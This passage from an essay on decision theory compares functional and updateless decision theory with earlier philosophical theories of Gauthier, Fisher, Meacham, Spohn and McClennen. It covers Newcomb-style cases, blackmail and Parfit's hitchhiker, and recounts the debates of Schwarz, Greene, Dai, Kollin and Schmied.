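| **CDT** | Both | Both | Refuses | No | No |
| **EDT** | One | Both | Refuses | No | No |
| **Disposition-based** | One | One | Pays | Yes, from the critical point | No |
| **Cohesive, evidential** | One | One | Pays | Yes, from initial beliefs | No |
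| **Cohesive, causal** | One | One | Pays | Yes, from initial beliefs | No |
| **Spohn's** | One | One, if the early decision covers it | Pays, if the early decision covers it | Only through an early decision | No |
| **UDT** | One | One | Pays | Yes | Yes |
| **FDT** | One | One | Pays, if it compares policies from before the toss | Yes, in that version | Yes |

The coin toss depends most directly on prior policy, because paying seems worthwhile only when judged from before the toss. An agent following FDT therefore pays only if it still ranks policies by the probabilities it held before the toss.

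Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the results in Newcomb's problem with two imagined experiments. The first holds the prediction fixed and varies the act, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. The second varies people's decision theories before the prediction, and those whose theories lead them to take one box usually get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that someone who cares only about causation can still favour taking one box, even when both are transparent, by evaluating decision theories instead of acts.

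### Predictors and copies beyond the agent's influence

The answers in the table are similar because the agent can influence the prediction. If the predictor instead made its prediction before the agent was born, Fisher's theory and the causal version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommend taking both boxes, because no disposition or commitment of the agent's could have affected the prediction. Spohn's argument fails too, since a decision can't cause an earlier event. UDT and FDT still recommend one box if the predictor worked out what the agent's algorithm would choose. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory also recommends one box, because following a one-box strategy is still good evidence that the box is full.

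A one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two machines with the same program has a similar structure. If one machine was copied from the other after the original's disposition formed, that disposition helped cause the copy's. But if two factories built the machines independently, neither influences the other, so Fisher's theory, Spohn's and the causal version of Meacham's recommend defecting. UDT and FDT recommend cooperating because both moves are outputs of the same computation. An agent following the evidential version of Meacham's theory also cooperates if her initial beliefs make it likely enough that the two moves will match. Because she treats correlation as a reason to act, she may also refuse to smoke in the lesion case, where FDT recommends smoking.

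Spohn's graph looks much like FDT's because in each a single node influences both the prediction and the act. But Spohn's node is an event in one person's mind, with a date and ordinary effects, while FDT's is the output of a function, which has no date or location and can determine what happens in several places. FDT therefore covers more cases, but it requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. *On Functional Decision Theory* asks why the agent should not simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. That supposition could easily be true, and it would be enough for a theory like Fisher's.

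Schwarz also gives a case in which FDT's extra coverage seems to be a drawback. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have existed. FDT therefore recommends having the child. Fisher's theory doesn't, because the man's disposition had no effect on his father's. Schwarz regards FDT's recommendation as a clear failure, but it follows from the same principle that leads two independently built machines to cooperate.

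## Late recognition of the earlier work, 2011 to 2026

The 2017 paper on FDT already named Gauthier, Meacham and Spohn, but only in a list. Most of the comparison with earlier theories came over the following years from other people, including a referee, a philosopher defending a broader approach to decision theory, and participants in online discussions.

### The list in the FDT paper

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT as "an entirely new decision theory", then say that many people have explored ideas "reminiscent of FDT", citing Gauthier's 1994 article, Drescher's book, Dai's 2009 post, Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, Meacham's article and Spohn's. They borrow a theorem from the causal decision theorist James Joyce, and acknowledge that philosophers had long known that an agent could end up richer than followers of either CDT or EDT. They say their own contribution is a single, simple rule that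 achieves this without special adjustments for each new problem.

This is a fuller acknowledgement than Yudkowsky gave in 2010, when he didn't mention Gauthier. But the list omits Fisher and McClennen, and it cites Gauthier for "Assure and Threaten" (1994), in which he had given up the view closest to FDT. Under FDT, people should refuse blackmail even when refusing will ruin them. Gauthier's theory of the 1980s can support this, because the disposition to refuse is worth having, but his 1994 test does not, because someone ruined by refusing is worse off than if he had never resolved to refuse.

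### A referee's report

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published most of his report on his blog in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that FDT closely resembles Fisher's theory and the one in *Morals by Agreement*, and that the paper mentions neither and should explain how FDT relates to them. He had recommended that the journal let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of revisions.

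Schwarz may have read a draft that did not yet cite Gauthier's 1994 article, or he may have meant only the theory in the 1986 book. Either way, adding Gauthier's name to a list doesn't provide the explanation Schwarz asked for.

Schwarz kept his reasons for criticizing the paper separate from his reasons for rejecting FDT. He doesn't think a paper should be turned down because its arguments fail to convince him, since published arguments rarely do. One of his objections to FDT involves a blackmailer who threatens to ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and normally threatens only those people. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely threatened. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid the threat.

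His word "extremely" matters because the case for refusing depends on how rarely the blackmailer is wrong. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and she misjudges people with probability ε. Someone who would refuse loses ε × $1,000,000 on average, and someone who would pay loses (1 − ε) × $1, so refusing is the better policy only if ε is below about one in a million. If she is right 99% of the time, refusing costs $10,000 on average. But if she is reliable enough, then under FDT someone she has misjudged should still accept ruin rather than pay $1.

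The LessWrong commenter dxu defended this advice by arguing that the person facing the threat can't assume he is real. He may exist only as a possibility the blackmailer is considering, and his decision to refuse may stop her from making the threat. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He saw roughly what dxu meant but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice. He had already conceded that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

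Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the claim that FDT agents do better than others. Schwarz pointed out that this depends on whom one compares. In a blackmail case, those who pay do better among people who have been threatened, but those who would refuse can do better among everyone the blackmailer might have threatened. Even on the second comparison, FDT agents would do badly in a world where someone set out to punish them. Yudkowsky and Soares call such cases unfair because they penalize agents for how they decide rather than for what they do. Schwarz replied that a causal theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the payoff depends on what is in a box, which the chooser can't control.

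Schwarz also thought there was an easier way to design agents who resist blackmail. An agent who follows causal decision theory will refuse to pay if she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, and she will cooperate with her twin in the prisoner's dilemma if she cares about the twin's prison sentence as much as her own. Hirshleifer and Frank had explained pride and guilt in the same way in the 1980s. An agent with these motives still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought that problem practically never arises.

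Another objection concerns the false mathematical suppositions that FDT requires. Mathematicians also make such suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but there anything follows from the false statement. If FDT worked this way, an agent who supposed that FDT recommended taking both boxes could infer that the opaque box was empty, that it held a million dollars, and that it held a round square. Schwarz knew of no good model for supposing something impossible that avoids this result. He also asked whether supposing that FDT gives different advice in one problem changes its advice in others. If it can, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in an unrelated problem.

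Fisher's and Gauthier's theories avoid this difficulty because they are about dispositions. To compare FDT with these theories, Yudkowsky and Soares would have had to say what advantage FDT has that makes up for the difficulty.

### Greene's success-first tradition

Also in 2018, Greene grouped Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham as "success-first" theorists, and included Bratman's work on intentions. These philosophers cared more about connecting rationality closely with doing well than about defending a particular definition of expected utility. EDT does not belong to the group, because its followers usually get rich in the standard Newcomb's problem but stay poor when both boxes are transparent.

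Greene starts from the idea that rationality should not be a handicap. A person may fail to get what she wants because of weak abilities, false beliefs or bad luck. Among people who don't differ in these ways, we might expect the most rational to do best. But if being rational means always choosing the act with the best effects, people who reliably do so can end up poorer than people who don't.

He therefore proposes testing decision theories in the way a pharmacist tests drugs. The pharmacist varies the treatment and controls for everything else. The decision theorist varies the theory that agents use, and works out from the description of the problem how well they would do on average. Two conditions keep the test fair:

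- The agents' beliefs match the real chances, so no theory looks bad because of a false belief.
- The rewards don't depend on which theory an agent uses, except through the choices it leads her to make.

Newcomb's problem meets the second condition because the predictor rewards people for the choice it predicts, however they reach that choice. This is close to the standard of fairness that Yudkowsky and Soares use. In the smoking case, neither smoking nor following a theory that recommends it affects the lesion, so an agent loses nothing by following one. Greene's method thus supports both taking one box and smoking, the combination that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted from a single rule.

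Greene traces the method to Schelling. In one example, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and if they choose at random they match half the time. Most people say heads, so they match much more often. Schelling concluded that if people need some rule to succeed, the best one they can find is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

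The method does not settle the dispute with CDT, because a causal theorist can say that the test evaluates the wrong thing. In a reply to a reader, Schwarz suggested comparing theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He thought selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. Greene allows that someone who judges acts by their effects can accept that rational people sometimes end up poorer. He rejects only the excuse that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

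Greene also cited a 2015 paper on AI by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and remarked that many seemingly intelligent people in fields related to artificial intelligence would take one box even when both were transparent. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius had called such people "insane". Greene thought their view made sense because they were evaluating decision theories rather than acts.

### What people at MIRI conceded

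In a public online Q&A in 2019, someone asked Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), why academic experts seemed sceptical of the institute's decision theories. Shlegeris guessed that Schwarz's complaints about the missing discussion of Fisher and Gauthier were entirely legitimate. He was not persuaded by Schwarz's objections to FDT itself, and thought that academic critics had missed some of the reasons for it.

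Another participant, who defended the institute's work, said that the FDT paper had described its place in the literature poorly because it was written by AI researchers who didn't know the philosophy well. He thought FDT belonged to the tradition that Greene, an academic philosopher, had described, which the paper itself had not set out.

Shlegeris suggested that philosophers were less interested than he was in which decision theory to write into an intelligent machine. A participant sympathetic to CDT distinguished a criterion of rightness, which determines which choices are rational, from a decision procedure, which is a method that an agent follows. Someone can accept CDT as the criterion and still build a machine that takes one box, because building it before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box. The participant did not think anyone should build machines that always follow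 CDT, and doubted that the other CDT supporters he knew would want to.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same distinction in a critique of FDT that year. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly looking for the best procedure, so he found it odd to present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT, which philosophers propose as criteria. The defender of MIRI's work replied that a good decision is good for the same reasons whether it is made in a brain or a computer.

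The difference in aims helps explain why causal theorists weren't excited by FDT. The missing references are much harder to explain this way, because Gauthier, McClennen and Fisher were all proposing standards of rational choice, and Yudkowsky and Soares also describe FDT as a normative theory. Poor knowledge of the literature is a better explanation, and people on MIRI's own side gave it.

### Dai and Kollin on who had which idea

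LessWrong readers could also learn about the earlier work from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essays appear on the site. He wrote two on Gauthier's constrained maximization in the winter of 2021–22. But Dai later remarked on LessWrong that academics had neither taken up nor rediscovered any of his ideas, including UDT, and asked how large academia's blind spots were. The discussion that followed refers to a post Dai published in September 2023, so it took place that month or later.

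Sylvester Kollin, who writes on decision theory, replied that UDT was not rigorous enough for academics to discuss and that nobody had published a paper on it. He quoted an interview in which the philosopher Hilary Greaves said she could not tell whether the theories from AI research were real competitors or just intriguing ideas. He also questioned how new UDT was, since it resembled McClennen's resolute choice and Meacham's cohesive decision theory. Another commenter turned Dai's question around and asked how large LessWrong's blind spots were.

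Dai thought this was unfair. He had come across Meacham's and Spohn's papers but forgotten them, because he had not worked actively on decision theory for some years. He granted that cohesive decision theory seemed equivalent to an updateless version of EDT or CDT. But UDT also treats a choice as the output of a computation that may be running in several places, and Dai knew of no academic who had combined that idea with updatelessness before FDT.

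Dai relied partly on "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on FDT by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. He said it cites Meacham and Spohn, among others. He assumed that Levinstein and Soares had searched the literature and would have told him about any theory very similar to UDT. He also thought the journal's referees would have objected if FDT had already existed under another name.

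The title refers to a story that Gibbard and Harper, who defended CDT, used as an example of unstable deliberation. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in the city he predicted. Once you decide on one city, you have reason to expect Death there, so the other looks better, and a causal theorist may keep changing her mind. Greene points out that if Death is almost never wrong, nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow, so the best theory is one that sends them to the more pleasant city.

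Kollin replied that resolute choice was hardly obscure. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* covers it in a section of its introductory article on dynamic choice and mentions it in its article on decision theory. He added that academics who had looked at LessWrong's theories had mostly been critical, and that philosophers study many other questions about choice. He saw no special reason for them to pursue Dai's combination.

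The works that people named as forerunners varied considerably:

| Earlier writer | Yudkowsky and Soares | *On Functional Decision Theory* | Greene's tradition | Kollin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gauthier** | 1994 article | 1986 book | Yes | No |
| **McClennen** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Drescher** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Fisher** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Meacham** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
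| **Spohn** | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Kollin was right that Meacham preceded Dai on the updateless part. A commenter noted that Meacham's published article lists 2008 as the year the journal received it, so Meacham had submitted a version before Dai's 2009 post. Dai's original remark that academics had come up with none of his ideas was too strong. Resolute choice is a looser match, as Kollin said, because it requires agents to keep to their plans but doesn't tell them to maximize expected utility according to their initial beliefs.

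Dai's narrower claim about the combination is better supported. Kollin suggested that adding Spohn's version of CDT to Meacham's theory would give something close to UDT or FDT, but he did not name anyone who had done it. Even that combination would not make independently built copies cooperate, because it is causal. Dai's appeal to referees is weaker support, because Schwarz, who refereed the other FDT paper, did say that it closely resembled existing theories.

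### Where the ideas appeared

Publication habits probably also kept the two groups apart. Dai dislikes writing academic papers and had never found a rigorous version of UDT without serious problems. He had come to see it as a promising research direction rather than a finished theory, so academics had to piece it together from blog posts. LessWrong writers would have had to find Meacham's theory in one section of an article on another subject, with most of the discussion in a footnote, and Fisher never published his paper.

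A commenter who had worked in physics offered another explanation, that academics advance by impressing their peers and so work on topics their peers already care about. This might explain why philosophers didn't pursue Dai's ideas, but not why LessWrong writers overlooked the philosophers' ideas. Difficulty finding sources is also a weak explanation for missing Gauthier and McClennen, who had both published well-known books. McClennen's idea, resolute choice, was still under discussion. Kollin's impression was that most philosophers reject it, but Andreou examined the case for it in a book published in 2022.

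### FDT as a theory of commitment

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which dates from 2023 or later because it cites work from that year, tries to make FDT acceptable to philosophers by returning to the older idea of commitment. Everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself in advance never to pay a blackmailer who can predict you, you should. Schmied proposes a "great commitment", made once and as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who keeps this commitment pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and refuses the blackmailer, as an FDT agent does. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how to make our future selves act irrationally when that is useful.

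Schmied tests the idea on a variant of a case by MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. If you take the right one, it will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box, and it would have left that box empty if it had expected you to take the left. It makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. Under FDT, you should take the left box, although you can see the bomb.

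Before the prediction, committing to the left box almost certainly saves you the cleaning, with a 10⁻²⁴ risk of burning to death. If the cleaning is as bad as losing $100, the commitment is worth making unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. People take much larger risks to save time whenever they drive. The commitment therefore looks reasonable in advance, even to someone who would think it mad to take the left box once the bomb was visible.

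This extends Parfit's position on the man who drugs himself to defeat a robber to every case in which a commitment would help. It also has the problem raised by Kavka's toxin puzzle, that a person who thinks keeping a commitment will be irrational may be unable to make it simply by deciding to. Schmied thinks that people can form a strong enough attachment to "acting correctly", and compares this to resolving to get up early. But getting up early usually still seems sensible in the morning, while taking the bomb does not seem sensible when the time comes.

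The claim that commitment theory gives the same advice as FDT also needs qualifying, because a commitment made today can't affect a prediction made yesterday. Schmied replies that nobody has yet predicted people accurately enough for this to matter. The great commitment also covers only the updateless part of FDT. It doesn't determine whether an agent should expect an independently built copy to choose as she does, which Schmied treats as a separate question.

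Schmied offers the idea mainly to begin the conversation, and thinks that LessWrong's own view is closer to the truth. The essay opens a series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which argues that the full theory makes sense only with further metaphysical assumptions, and then defends them. Dai objected to the compromise. He cared more about what "rational" means than about winning agreement on particular cases, and did not want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational while there might still be an account on which we should always do what is rational.
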